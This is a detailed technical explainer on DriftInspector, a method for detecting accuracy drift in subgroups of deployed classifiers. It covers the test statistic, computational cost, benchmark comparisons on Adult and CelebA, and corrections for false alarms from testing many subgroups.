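The mean of the Beta distribution is the accuracy the subgroup would have with one extra right answer and one extra wrong one. These extra answers matter most when the subgroup has few records or no errors. A subgroup with no records in the current window has a mean of 0.5 and a large variance of 1/12, whereas its plain accuracy would be zero divided by zero. If the model is right on all 40 records of a subgroup, the usual variance estimate is zero, which implies certainty that the model is always right there. The Beta variance is small but above zero.

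DriftInspector computes the mean and variance for both windows and combines them into

t = |m_R − m_C| / √(v_R + v_C),

where R stands for the reference window and C for the current one. The formula comes from Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages with unequal variances. It expresses the difference between the windows as a multiple of its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.

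Suppose the model was right on 180 of a subgroup's 200 records in the reference window and on 24 of 40 in the current window. In a busier month, the current window might have contained 80 records, with the model right on 48 of them.

| Window | Right | m | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 180 of 200 | 0.8960 | 0.000459 |
| Current, 40 records | 24 of 40 | 0.5952 | 0.005603 |
| Current, 80 records | 48 of 80 | 0.5976 | 0.002897 |

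With 40 current records, the difference in means is 0.3008 and its standard error is the square root of 0.006062, or 0.0779, so t is about 3.9. With 80 records, the standard error falls to 0.0579 and t rises to about 5.2. Accuracy drops from 90% to 60% in both cases, but the evidence for a real change is stronger with 80 records. The current window contributes most of the uncertainty, with 92% of the combined variance in the 40-record case.

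### When the alarm goes off

Giobergia and colleagues compare t directly with an alarm threshold, which they set at 5 in their experiments. They don't convert t into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. At a threshold of 5, the 30-point drop in the example would set off the alarm with 80 records but not with 40.

DriftInspector reports drift in the data if even one subgroup is above the threshold. The list of subgroups includes the whole population, so a fall in overall accuracy can also trigger a report.

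On the Adult dataset, thresholds close to 5 were best at distinguishing runs with injected drift from runs without it, as long as the affected subgroup had less than 10% of the records. Whether 5 is strict enough for so many tests is a separate question.

The formula for t uses the absolute difference in accuracy, so a marked improvement also triggers an alert. Users have to check the sign of the change to tell an improvement from a decline. The paper's formula subtracts current accuracy from reference accuracy, which makes a decline positive, but its results tables show declines as negative numbers.

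After an alarm, DriftInspector ranks the subgroups by t. Giobergia and colleagues shorten the list with a version of DivExplorer's pruning, which drops a subgroup if its extra item hardly changes t. In one CelebA test, they blurred photographs of young people with big lips, lipstick and wavy hair. That subgroup had a t of 39.8, and adding "heavy makeup" raised it to 42.9. With a tolerance of 5, this increase of 3.1 is too small, so pruning would remove the narrower subgroup.

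### How the work grows

Suppose a batch has N records and the list has K subgroups, built from I different items. A record has u items on average and a subgroup has l. Multiplying the matrices by going through every entry would take N × K × I steps. But most entries are zero, and a sparse multiplication skips them, so it processes only the items that a record and a subgroup share.

If items were spread at random, a given item would be in a record with probability u/I and in a subgroup with probability l/I. Adding this up over all I items, a record and a subgroup would share u × l / I items on average. The sparse multiplication would then take about

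N × K × u × l / I

steps. In the version of Adult that Sagadeeva and Boehm used, each record has 14 attributes and there are 162 items. If the subgroups had six items on average, a record and a subgroup would share 14 × 6 / 162, or about half an item. The full multiplication goes through all 162 items for each pair, so it would take roughly 300 times as many steps.

Giobergia and colleagues note that the assumption of a random spread doesn't always hold. Mining selects itemsets made of items that many records contain, so the real number of steps will be higher. It can't exceed N × K × l, because a record can't share more items with a subgroup than the subgroup contains.

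Adding up the right and wrong answers takes about one step per membership. If the batch resembles the training data, there are at least N × K × s memberships, or about 1.9 million for 1,000 Adult records and a threshold of 1%. The maximum is 16.4 million, or 16,384 per record. The t statistics add only one short calculation per subgroup.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of records and, for subgroups of similar length, to the number of subgroups. A lower support threshold keeps more subgroups, so every future batch takes longer to check.

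The computer can run out of memory before running time becomes a problem. For 1,000 Adult records, the table of counts has 192 million cells. Many of them hold partial matches, such as the 2 for record 10, which matches two of the three items in {female, under 36, private}. The computer has to store these counts until it has compared them with the number of items required.

Sagadeeva and Boehm faced the same problem on a larger scale. SliceLine had to evaluate 27,288 three-item itemsets on their US census dataset of about 2.5 million records, and a table with a cell for each record and itemset would have 67 billion cells. SliceLine instead processes the itemsets in blocks, 16 at a time by default. Using blocks was up to 2.8 times as fast on the census data as evaluating one itemset at a time, because several itemsets could share each pass over the records. Very large blocks used so much memory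 that they were slower than single itemsets. A monitor can also divide its work into blocks of subgroups or records without changing the sums.

### Measured running times

Giobergia and colleagues compared DriftInspector with seven existing drift detectors, running a separate copy of each detector for every subgroup. The chi-squared detector compares the counts of right and wrong answers in two windows. ADWIN checks for a change in the average within a window whose length it adjusts, and KSWIN compares the distribution of the latest values with that of earlier ones. The researchers report running times in seconds per record.

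| Method | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 0.0120 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
| Separate chi-squared detectors | 1.2867 | 0.1249 | 0.0359 |
| Separate ADWIN detectors | 2.1340 | 0.2095 | 0.0610 |
| Separate KSWIN detectors | 25.1528 | 2.5874 | 0.7769 |

At a support threshold of 1%, DriftInspector would need about 12 seconds for a batch of 1,000 records at this rate. The chi-squared detectors would need 21 minutes and the KSWIN detectors seven hours. In a day, DriftInspector could check about 7.2 million records, compared with 67,000 for the chi-squared detectors.

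DriftInspector is about 107 times as fast as the chi-squared detectors at a threshold of 1% and about 90 times as fast at 10%, although the second ratio is imprecise because 0.0004 has only one significant digit. All the methods speed up by similar factors as the threshold rises, as expected if the number of subgroups determines running time.

The separate detectors were so slow that Giobergia and colleagues timed them on only a few batches. They also didn't measure how well these detectors find drifts when each is run on a single subgroup, so the comparison covers only speed.

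Most of the speed probably comes from the shared counting and little from the t statistic. A chi-squared test needs only four numbers per subgroup, the counts of right and wrong answers in each window, and the matrix products supply all four. That test could therefore be used instead with little extra computation. Using the same sums would be harder with ADWIN, which processes results one after another and has to keep a history for each subgroup.

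The times for DriftInspector don't include mining the subgroups, which takes most of the time in a single audit. Pastor and colleagues found that computing the error rates and their significance in DivExplorer took less than 7% of the time needed to extract the itemsets. However, a monitor with a fixed list mines the subgroups only once. DivExplorer needed at most 20 seconds for Adult, and DriftInspector would check only about 1,700 records in that time if the two ran at comparable speeds.

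## How well does subgroup monitoring find drifts that overall monitoring misses?

Checking 192,099 subgroups is worth the computation only if it catches drifts that one overall check would miss. Giobergia and colleagues first used artificial data to measure how much global detectors miss. They later compared DriftInspector with global detectors on the Adult and CelebA datasets.

### How small a drift can a global detector see?

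The artificial data come from the Agrawal generator, a program that invents loan applications with nine attributes, such as salary, age and zip code. It offers ten rules for deciding which loans to approve. Giobergia and colleagues trained a small decision tree on 10,000 applications that followed one rule, then ran it on 200 batches of 1,000. In half of the runs they switched to another rule, but only for one randomly chosen subgroup, such as applicants aged 25 to 30 who earn $75,000 to $100,000. The switch was gradual. At batch t, an application in the subgroup followed the new rule with probability

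1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − 100)/100)),

which is about 2% at the start, 50% at batch 100 and 98% at the end.

The subgroup's size ranged from 1% to 100% of the applications, with 100 runs per size. The sizes are approximate. In a check of the procedure that generates the subgroups, 83% of them came within one percentage point of the target size. An error of one point is small for a target of 50%, but for a target of 1% it is as large as the target.

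The four detectors in the test process the model's right and wrong answers in order and have no information about subgroups:

- DDM (Drift Detection Method) tracks the error rate and its standard deviation. It raises an alarm when their sum reaches the lowest error rate so far plus three times the lowest standard deviation.
- EDDM (Early Drift Detection Method) tracks the distance between one error and the next, which shrinks when errors become more frequent.
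- HDDM (Hoeffding Drift Detection Method) compares recent results with older ones, using Hoeffding's inequality to decide how large a difference chance could produce.
- FHDDM (Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Method) applies the same inequality to smaller windows so that it can react sooner.

All four detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup held about 10% of the applications or more, but none did well on smaller subgroups, where they missed drifts. The false-alarm rate hardly varied with subgroup size, as expected, since a run without drift has no drifting subgroup. DDM was among the first to improve as the subgroup grew, while EDDM continued to miss drifts in larger subgroups. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), EDDM suits changes that build up at a moderate pace, like the ones here, but is sensitive to noise. Noise may explain its poor result, since the researchers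 randomly disturbed the applicants' attributes to make the task harder.

Dilution accounts for the missed drifts. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error rate measured on n records exceeds the true rate by less than

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

except with probability δ at most. With δ = 0.0001, this margin is 6.8 percentage points for 1,000 records and 2.1 points for 10,000. A total collapse in a subgroup with 2% of the records is still within the margin after 10,000 records, whereas one in a subgroup with 10% of them exceeds the margin within 1,000. HDDM needs a somewhat larger difference than this, because it compares two measured averages. Yet even a 1% subgroup contributes about 2,000 applications over the 200 batches, which is plenty to reveal a collapse if a monitor looks at them separately.

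The global detectors had favourable conditions in this benchmark. Giobergia and colleagues tuned their settings on the same dataset and counted a run as drifting only if a detector raised enough alarms, using 30% of the runs to choose the required number. Without such tuning, false alarms can be a serious problem. Oda tried a range of settings for DDM and EDDM on simulated streams without drift, and both detectors raised false alarms at every setting.

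### DriftInspector against seven global detectors

For the tests on Adult and CelebA, Giobergia and colleagues trained on half of each dataset and divided the rest into 30 batches. The first ten batches were unchanged, drift increased over the next ten, and it stayed at full strength in the last ten. On Adult, they flipped the correct answers for members of one subgroup, which changes the relation between inputs and answers. On CelebA, they blurred the subgroup's photographs, which changes the inputs. The CelebA model predicted whether a face had the label "attractive", a subjective judgement that could plausibly shift over time.

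DriftInspector compared five unchanged batches with five from the last phase, so the test doesn't measure how quickly it detects a drift that is still growing. Each subgroup size had up to 50 runs with drift and the same number without.

The table gives averages over all subgroup sizes. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drifts detected, and a perfect score is 1. False alarms are given as a percentage of the runs without drift, and missed drifts as a percentage of the runs with drift. Page-Hinkley adds up deviations from the average error rate and signals drift when the total passes a limit. Fisher's exact test is similar to the chi-squared test.

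| Detector | Adult F1 | Adult false alarms | Adult missed drifts | CelebA F1 | CelebA false alarms | CelebA missed drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 0.902 | 1.6% | 14.6% | 0.991 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DDM | 0.797 | 1.8% | 25.3% | 0.892 | 6.7% | 12.1% |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.789 | 1.8% | 26.0% | 0.775 | 56.6% | 1.5% |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.689 | 10.0% | 34.8% | 0.811 | 17.6% | 16.8% |
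| Chi-squared | 0.670 | 7.4% | 37.7% | 0.786 | 17.8% | 19.8% |
| ADWIN | 0.580 | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.801 | 0.0% | 24.3% |
| KSWIN | 0.577 | 41.5% | 39.4% | 0.691 | 86.1% | 1.7% |
| HDDM | 0.571 | 2.4% | 45.6% | 0.804 | 8.3% | 20.8% |

On Adult, DriftInspector missed 14.6% of the drifts, while DDM, the best global detector, missed 25.3% with almost the same rate of false alarms. Most methods were nearly perfect for subgroups with at least 10% of the records, so DriftInspector's advantage comes from smaller subgroups. On CelebA, Page-Hinkley and KSWIN missed as few drifts as DriftInspector, but only because they raised alarms in most runs, with or without drift.

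DriftInspector probably did better on CelebA partly because there was more data. Five batches contain about 17,100 photographs on CelebA and about 4,070 records on Adult, so a subgroup with 1% of the data has about 171 members per window on CelebA and only 41 on Adult. The alarm goes off when t, the difference in accuracy between the windows measured in standard errors, exceeds 5. If the model was right about 35 of the 41 people in the reference window, it would have to be right about no more than 15 of 41 in the current window to set off the alarm, a drop in accuracy from 85% to 37%. The good results for small subgroups therefore depend on the drifts being severe. A deployed model could lose 20 percentage points of accuracy for 1% of its population without setting off this alarm.

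The choice of subgroups also made the task easier, because the drifts followed itemsets, which are what DriftInspector monitors. In practice, a model might start failing for people who have recently changed jobs, and no itemset in the Adult dataset describes them. The researchers' own Agrawal benchmark would have been a harder test, because its random ranges of age or salary need not match the fixed ranges used for mining. However, the published DriftInspector experiments use the Agrawal generator only for drifts that affect everyone.

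All seven competing methods used only the overall results, so the comparison measures the benefit of monitoring subgroups. It doesn't show whether DriftInspector's t statistic is better than the alternatives. A chi-squared test on every subgroup might have found just as many drifts.

The competing detectors are also fairly weak baselines. When Cerqueira and colleagues injected four types of abrupt drift into data streams, ADWIN detected 40% to 55% of the drifts on average, depending on the type, and DDM detected 4% to 29%. The detectors' ranking also varies between benchmarks. ADWIN missed far more drifts than DDM on Adult, but it ranked highest for finding true drift points in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026).

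### Does the right subgroup come first?

Whoever investigates an alarm will probably read only the top of DriftInspector's list of subgroups. Giobergia and colleagues scored how well the list was ordered, defining a subgroup's relevance as the share of its records they had altered. The score, called nDCG, adds up the relevance of the listed subgroups, with less weight for lower places, and divides the sum by the highest possible total.

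For the first ten places in the ranking, DriftInspector scored 0.975 on CelebA and 0.707 on Adult, while random orders scored 0.305 and 0.151. Scores for the full ranking are less informative because on Adult a random order already scores 0.825, compared with 0.931 for DriftInspector.

Even with a high score, the injected subgroup may not rank first. In the CelebA run with blurred photographs of young people with big lips, lipstick and wavy hair, DriftInspector ranked the injected subgroup 17th, with a t of 39.8. Many of the subgroups ranked above it were subsets of it. The top-ranked subgroup, with a t of 43.8, also required heavy makeup, an oval face and arched eyebrows.

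Everyone in that narrower subgroup also belongs to the injected one, so all of its photographs were blurred too. Accuracy fell by 91 percentage points there, compared with 62 points in the injected subgroup, and the bigger drop outweighed the smaller number of photographs. (The paper's text gives the 62-point drop as 0.62%, but the table has 0.62 as a fraction, and only a drop of 62 points fits such a large t.)

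A drop of 91 points leaves an accuracy of at most 9%, far worse than guessing, so blurring must have pushed the model towards one answer. The model may have started to call nearly every blurred face unattractive, in which case accuracy would fall furthest in the subgroups where most faces were labelled "attractive".

The nDCG score counts these subsets as perfect answers because all their records were altered. It usefully measures whether the top of the list contains people affected by the drift, but not whether the list describes the affected group correctly. An engineer who read only the first entry would look for a problem affecting people with arched eyebrows and oval faces.

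Pruning helps with this and moved the injected subgroup to second place. The subgroup now ranked first had heavy makeup in place of lipstick. Shapley values divide the loss of accuracy among a subgroup's items according to how much each one adds, on average, when it joins the others. By this measure, big lips and wavy hair contributed most to the drop in the injected subgroup. The label "young" contributed least, probably because 80% of all the photographs have it, so it does little to set the subgroup apart.

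Across all monitored subgroups, rosy cheeks and arched eyebrows were also among the top contributors, but neither was part of the injected itemset. Almost everyone in the injected subgroup (99.78%) was labeled "woman", and both features are common among women in the dataset. A user could easily mistake such a correlated attribute for the cause.

A simulation in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) also suggests that finding the affected group takes more data than detecting that something has changed. The simulated data had five categories, two of which drifted. With 500 records per window, the test clearly detected the drift but identified exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time. With 5,000 records, it identified them 98% of the time. DriftInspector has to choose among thousands of overlapping subgroups, which is much harder.

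### Drifts that affect everyone

A subgroup monitor should also notice when a model gets worse for the whole population. Giobergia and colleagues tested this on four artificial datasets, with 50 batches of 200 records each. DriftInspector classified every run correctly on Agrawal and on SEA, a dataset in which only some inputs matter. ADWIN, the best global detector on SEA, classified 84.3% of runs correctly.

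On Hyperplane, where the boundary between two classes rotates, DriftInspector correctly judged whether drift was present in 88.6% of the runs and Page-Hinkley in 92.9%. The published rates imply about 70 runs, so the difference is about three runs. On LED, which simulates a faulty digital display, DriftInspector was right in half of the runs, and none of the eight methods exceeded 51.4%. Half of the runs contained drift, so all eight methods were close to guessing.

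The F1 scores in that table don't seem to be comparable, though the paper highlights DriftInspector's 0.545 on LED as the best. The chi-squared detector missed every LED drift, so its F1 score should be zero, but the table lists 0.327. That figure matches the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing drift and one for recognizing its absence. DriftInspector's 0.545 matches only one of the two. The same average for DriftInspector would be about 0.495, slightly below KSWIN's 0.508.

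Monitoring subgroups as well does little harm to detection when drift affects the whole population, and it sometimes helps. However, DriftInspector applies the same strict threshold to the whole population as to every subgroup, so it may miss some of the milder drifts.

### A drift that nobody injected

The only published test of DriftInspector on naturally occurring drift used a spam filter and Enron emails from December 1999 to September 2005, about half of them spam. The filter was a simple decision tree that Giobergia and colleagues did not update after training. It came to flag more than 80% of the legitimate emails containing "date" or "schedule".

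The filter also missed more and more spam as spammers changed their methods. Global detectors could pick this up because it affected the emails as a whole, but only the subgroup analysis revealed the false spam flags. Emails containing both "enron" and "com" were much less affected, as expected, since those words occur throughout the company's mail.

This case is better evidence that subgroup failures can go unnoticed than the injected drifts are, and the researchers identified the cause directly from the words. But it is a single example and provides no rates of missed drifts or false alarms. A regularly retrained filter might also have learned to accept the company's new automated messages fairly quickly.

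### Evidence from other research groups

There seems to be no independent replication of the DriftInspector tests. The closest comparison is *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026), which used one detector, ADWIN, to decide when to retrain a model, running it both on overall errors and separately in five clusters of similar records. Across Adult and two other classification datasets, the per-cluster version gave higher average accuracy for seven of eleven model types and lower average accuracy for four. For most types, it also used roughly three to five times as many records for retraining.

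However, these mixed results provide little evidence about hidden drifts. Cabrera Martin and colleagues created drift by feeding the model one cluster after another, so the affected cluster usually made up most of the current data. Dilution was therefore hardly a problem for the overall detector.

Models can get worse unevenly on real data. Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. If the subgroup's share was similar at both hospitals, it contributed about 6.4 points (0.418 × 15.4) to the overall drop, so accuracy for the other patients hardly changed on average. They traced part of the problem to differences in how the hospitals' records of emergency visits were extracted. When they applied a model that predicts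 public health insurance coverage to Louisiana instead of Nebraska, accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup with about half of the people.

Both subgroups are far above the 10% level at which global detectors start to have trouble, and both cases compare two places instead of two periods. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations with 8,000 records from each of two populations, in which the relation between inputs and answers changed for only one subgroup. Their test detected the change in 56% of the datasets, compared with 26% for the better of two existing tests. Subgroup drift can therefore be hard to detect even with thousands of records and a purpose-built method.

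It is also uncertain how often a dataset's recorded attributes identify the groups where a model fails. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines a model that detects enlarged hearts in 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as patient demographics, and from 61% to 90% across groups that an algorithm formed from the images' learned features. The study compares groups at one time and doesn't track drift, but a monitor restricted to the recorded attributes would have missed the group with 61% accuracy.

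## How many false alarms does testing many subgroups cause?

DriftInspector's false-alarm rates on Adult and CelebA, 1.6% and 0%, are surprisingly low for a monitor with so many subgroups. If it tested 192,099 subgroups at the 5% significance level, it would report about 9,600 of them on average even when nothing had changed between the two windows.

The chance of at least one false alarm also rises quickly. For m independent tests, each with a false-alarm probability of α, it is

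1 − (1 − α)^m.

At α = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100 (*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, 2025). With 192,099 independent tests, a false alarm would be practically certain even if the comparison were run only once.

### Two ways to count the errors

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported subgroups that are false alarms, with the share set to zero if no subgroups are reported. If a monitor reports 200 subgroups and ten of them haven't really changed, the share for that comparison is 5%. The false discovery rate is the average of this share over many comparisons.

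*Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (Hanhijärvi, Puolamäki and Garriga, 2009) recommends controlling the family-wise error rate when a single false positive would be disastrous, as in drug safety tests. It describes the false discovery rate as more suitable for choosing candidates for further study. Subgroups flagged as drifting are usually such candidates, because an engineer will investigate them before changing the model.

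DriftInspector declares drift if even one subgroup exceeds the threshold, so its false-alarm rate on unchanged data is a family-wise error rate. When nothing has changed, this rate equals the false discovery rate, because every reported subgroup is a false alarm and the false share is zero if none are reported and 100% otherwise. A method that keeps the false discovery rate at 5% therefore also keeps the chance of an alarm on unchanged data at 5%. It is more lenient than a method that controls the family-wise error rate only when some subgroups really have drifted.

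### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, m, and reports only subgroups with a p-value of at most α/m. The expected number of false alarms is then at most m × α/m = α, so the probability of any false alarm is also at most α. This holds even if the tests depend on each other.

Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never reports fewer subgroups.

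The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It also sorts the p-values, but it finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × α/m and reports the first k subgroups. Here are the six smallest p-values from an invented comparison of ten subgroups, with α = 5%. The other four are all above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
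|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0220 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |

Without a correction, the monitor would report all six. It would report one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg includes the fourth subgroup, even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the fifth subgroup's p-value is below its limit.

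Holm's method has almost no advantage over Bonferroni's when the list of subgroups is long. After 1,000 reported subgroups out of 192,099, Holm's limit is about 0.5% higher than Bonferroni's. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit would be 1,000 times as high as Bonferroni's.

### Is a threshold of 5 strict enough?

If a subgroup hasn't changed and isn't very small, t is approximately the absolute value of a standard normal variable. It then exceeds 1.96 in about 5% of comparisons and DriftInspector's alarm threshold of 5 in about 0.000057% (a p-value of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷). Multiplying either rate by the number of subgroups gives a rough estimate of the expected number of false alarms at that threshold.

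| Subgroups tested | Expected above 1.96 | Expected above 5 | Bonferroni limit for t at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0000006 | 1.96 |
| 26,597 (CelebA) | 1,330 | 0.015 | 4.77 |
| 192,099 (Adult) | 9,605 | 0.11 | 5.15 |
| 1,920,990 | 96,050 | 1.1 | 5.57 |

For Adult, an average of about 0.11 subgroups per comparison exceed a threshold of 5 by chance, so the chance of a false alarm is at most about 11%. Guaranteeing at most a 5% chance would require a threshold of 5.15. For CelebA, a threshold of 4.77 would be enough, and the chance of a false alarm at 5 is at most about 1.5%. The threshold of 5 is therefore roughly what a Bonferroni correction would suggest, although Giobergia and colleagues arrived at it by experiment.

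They looked for the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the share of drifts detected plus the share of unchanged runs without an alarm, minus one. This measure gives equal weight to a one-point rise in missed drifts and a one-point rise in false alarms. In deployment, most comparisons probably involve no drift, so false alarms matter more. If only one comparison in 100 contains a drift, DriftInspector's average rates on Adult (85.4% of drifts detected and 1.6% false alarms) imply that about 65% of its alarms would be false. The researchers also chose the threshold on Adult and then reported results for the same dataset, which may make those results look slightly too good, so CelebA is a fairer test of the threshold.

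A fixed threshold also gives more false alarms as the number of subgroups grows. With ten times as many subgroups as on Adult, a threshold of 5 would give about one false exceedance per comparison. A small increase in the threshold, from 5.15 to 5.57, would restore the 5% guarantee.

The first few thousand tests increase the number of records needed much more than later tests do. For the same drop in accuracy, t grows with the square root of the number of records, so reaching 5.15 takes about seven times as many records as reaching 1.96, and reaching 5.57 takes about eight times as many.

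The support threshold also reduces the number of tests to correct for. Around 800 million itemsets could match at least one record in Adult, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would need a limit of about 6.5. Correcting for only the 192,099 frequent itemsets is valid because DriftInspector selects them by their support in the training data, without using later changes in accuracy. In *ATHOS*, Wang (2026) states the same rule for clinical trials, where researchers may exclude small subgroups based on patients' characteristics at the start of the trial, but not on the results of the treatment.

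### False alarms come in clusters

The measured false-alarm rate on Adult is 1.6%, well below the calculated maximum of 11%. Overlap between the subgroups probably explains much of the gap, because chance variation in the records they share can cause several false alarms at once.

Overlap between subgroups concentrates false exceedances in fewer comparisons but doesn't change their average number, because averages add up whether or not the tests are related. An average of 0.11 exceedances per comparison would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 1.6% if each false alarm involved about seven subgroups. This estimate is rough because the normal approximation isn't exact and the measured rate comes from a small number of false alarms.

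The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which false alarms never coincide, so it is too strict when subgroups overlap. In the extreme case, two itemsets cover the same records in both windows, as {under 36} and {under 36, private} do if every record under 36 is also private. Their tests always give the same result, but Bonferroni still counts them as two tests.

Wang gives a formula for how closely two tests are related. If treatment has no effect and outcomes don't vary with the attributes that define the subgroups, the correlation between their test statistics is approximately

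shared members / √(members of the first × members of the second).

The formula should hold approximately for two windows of the same data stream if nothing has changed and the model is about equally accurate in both subgroups. If 640 of 1,000 women work in the private sector, the correlation between the subgroup of all women and the subgroup of women in the private sector is 640 / √(1,000 × 640) = 0.8. Women and men share no members, so their correlation is zero.

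Wang applied the formula to 221 subgroups in a trial of HIV drugs, where the average correlation was 0.27. In a one-sided test at 2.5%, the first limit in Holm's method is 3.69. Accounting for the overlap lowers it to 3.48, the limit for about 100 independent tests. For the same effect, reaching the higher limit takes about 12% more patients, which is a modest loss for a correction that is so simple to apply.

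Clusters also affect how to read a Benjamini-Hochberg report, because its 5% false alarm rate is a share of subgroups, not of causes. Suppose one real drift shows up in 1,000 overlapping subgroups of Adult. The limit for t then falls from 5.15 to about 3.65, and about 50 unchanged subgroups could join the list. They would make up only 5% of the report, but they might point to a problem that doesn't exist, while the other 1,000 all describe a single cause.

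### Resampling the largest statistic

A monitor can find a threshold that accounts for the actual overlap between subgroups by simulating comparisons in which nothing has changed. It pools the labelled records from both windows and randomly splits them into two new windows of the original sizes. It then calculates t for every subgroup and keeps only the largest value. After 1,000 repetitions, the threshold is the 95th percentile of these maxima. Shuffled records keep all their attributes, so results for overlapping subgroups are correlated just as they are in the real data. If the effective number of independent tests on Adult is about 28,000, as the measured false-alarm rate suggests, this threshold would be around 4.8 instead of 5.15.

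A step-down version can detect slightly more drifted subgroups. After the monitor reports the subgroup with the largest t, it leaves that subgroup out and recalculates the maxima for the rest, which lowers the threshold for the next one. Holm's method steps down in the same way but doesn't account for the overlap between subgroups.

The extra computation is considerable but manageable. In the DriftInspector tests, two windows of Adult hold about 8,140 records, and each record belongs to an average of at least 1,921 monitored subgroups. Adding up the results therefore takes about 16 million steps per repetition, or 16 billion for 1,000 repetitions. The monitor finds the subgroups' members only once, but it has to store the membership matrix, or the records needed to rebuild it, rather than just the totals. In Wang's timing test, two kinds of resampling with 2,000 repetitions each took 1.2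 seconds for 2,000 patients and 5,000 subgroups.

Reshuffling is valid only if the order of the records doesn't matter when nothing has changed. Comparing a window of weekdays with one that includes a weekend might violate this condition even if the model is working normally.

Windows of different sizes can cause a less obvious problem. A subgroup's average accuracy may stay the same because the model has improved for some members and got worse for others. Wang proves that reshuffling can then misjudge how closely the tests are related, unless both sides of the comparison have the same number of records. In one example with ten subgroups and twice as many treated patients as controls, the true correlation is 0.35 but reshuffling gives 0.65, which raises the false-alarm rate from the intended 2.5% to 3.5%. In a similar example with 50 subgroups and a ratio of three to one, the rate reaches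 6.4%. DriftInspector's tests used windows of equal size, which avoids the problem, but it could affect a monitor that compares a long reference window with a short current one.

The alternative is a bootstrap that keeps each patient in their original treatment group and multiplies the patient's deviation from the group average by a random number. Each patient's number is the same in every subgroup they belong to, which preserves the overlap between subgroups. This works with unequal groups but needs plenty of data. In simulated trials with 200 patients, 1,497 subgroups and no treatment effect, the bootstrap alone produced false positives in 40% of trials. Wang's method, ATHOS, reports a subgroup only if it passes both the reshuffling and bootstrap tests, and it produced false positives in 2.6% of trials. In two comparisons from the HIV trial, ATHOS reported 188 and 73 subgroups, while Holm's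 method reported 179 and 62.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A test gives a yes or no for each subgroup, while a confidence bound also indicates how high the error rate could be. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the bootstrap to calculate bounds that all hold simultaneously with a chosen probability. They sample the original records with replacement to create a new dataset of the same size, measure how far each group's error rate moves from its original value, and record the largest deviation across groups. They repeat this many times to estimate how large the largest deviation is likely to be, and set the bounds accordingly.

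Small groups make this simple form of the method fail. An error rate based on ten people can vary greatly from one draw to the next, so the smallest groups would determine the largest deviation and make the bounds too wide to be useful for every group. Cherian and Candès therefore weight the deviations by group size before taking the maximum. For groups above a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, the width of the bound then shrinks with the square root of the number of records, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Smaller groups get much wider bounds, so the weighting works like a soft support threshold and the auditor doesn't have to exclude any group.

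Cherian and Candès illustrate the method on 4,000 artificial records with a model that predicts a range for each record. The ranges should contain the right answer 90% of the time. They checked this in 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input and found, with 95% confidence, that the ranges contain the right answer at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

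The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold for all groups in 90% of trials did so in 81% of trials with 200 records and 88% with 1,600. The method would also need to be adapted for drift monitoring, because Cherian and Candès compare every group with one common target. A monitor would compare each subgroup with its own past accuracy, which is also an estimate, so it would have to resample both the past and current windows.

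To flag groups with unusually high error rates, Cherian and Candès instead use Benjamini-Hochberg, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance that a model is fair. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) aims only to establish that some group falls below a required accuracy, which is easier than naming the affected groups.

Benjamini-Hochberg isn't valid for every kind of dependence between tests, but Cherian and Candès prove that it works in large samples for overlapping groups if each outcome is either right or wrong and the target is known. The reason is that a right answer on a shared record raises the measured accuracy of both groups, and a wrong answer lowers both. If the accuracy is a in one group, b in the other and c among their shared members, each shared record contributes

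c × (1 − a) × (1 − b) + (1 − c) × a × b

to the covariance between the two groups' totals of right answers. This can't be negative, so the groups' results never pull in opposite directions.

The proof covers one-sided tests, such as whether an error rate is too high. DriftInspector's t uses the absolute difference between two measured accuracies, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. The result would probably also apply to a version that tests only for declines in accuracy, because the covariances from the two windows are added together and neither can be negative.

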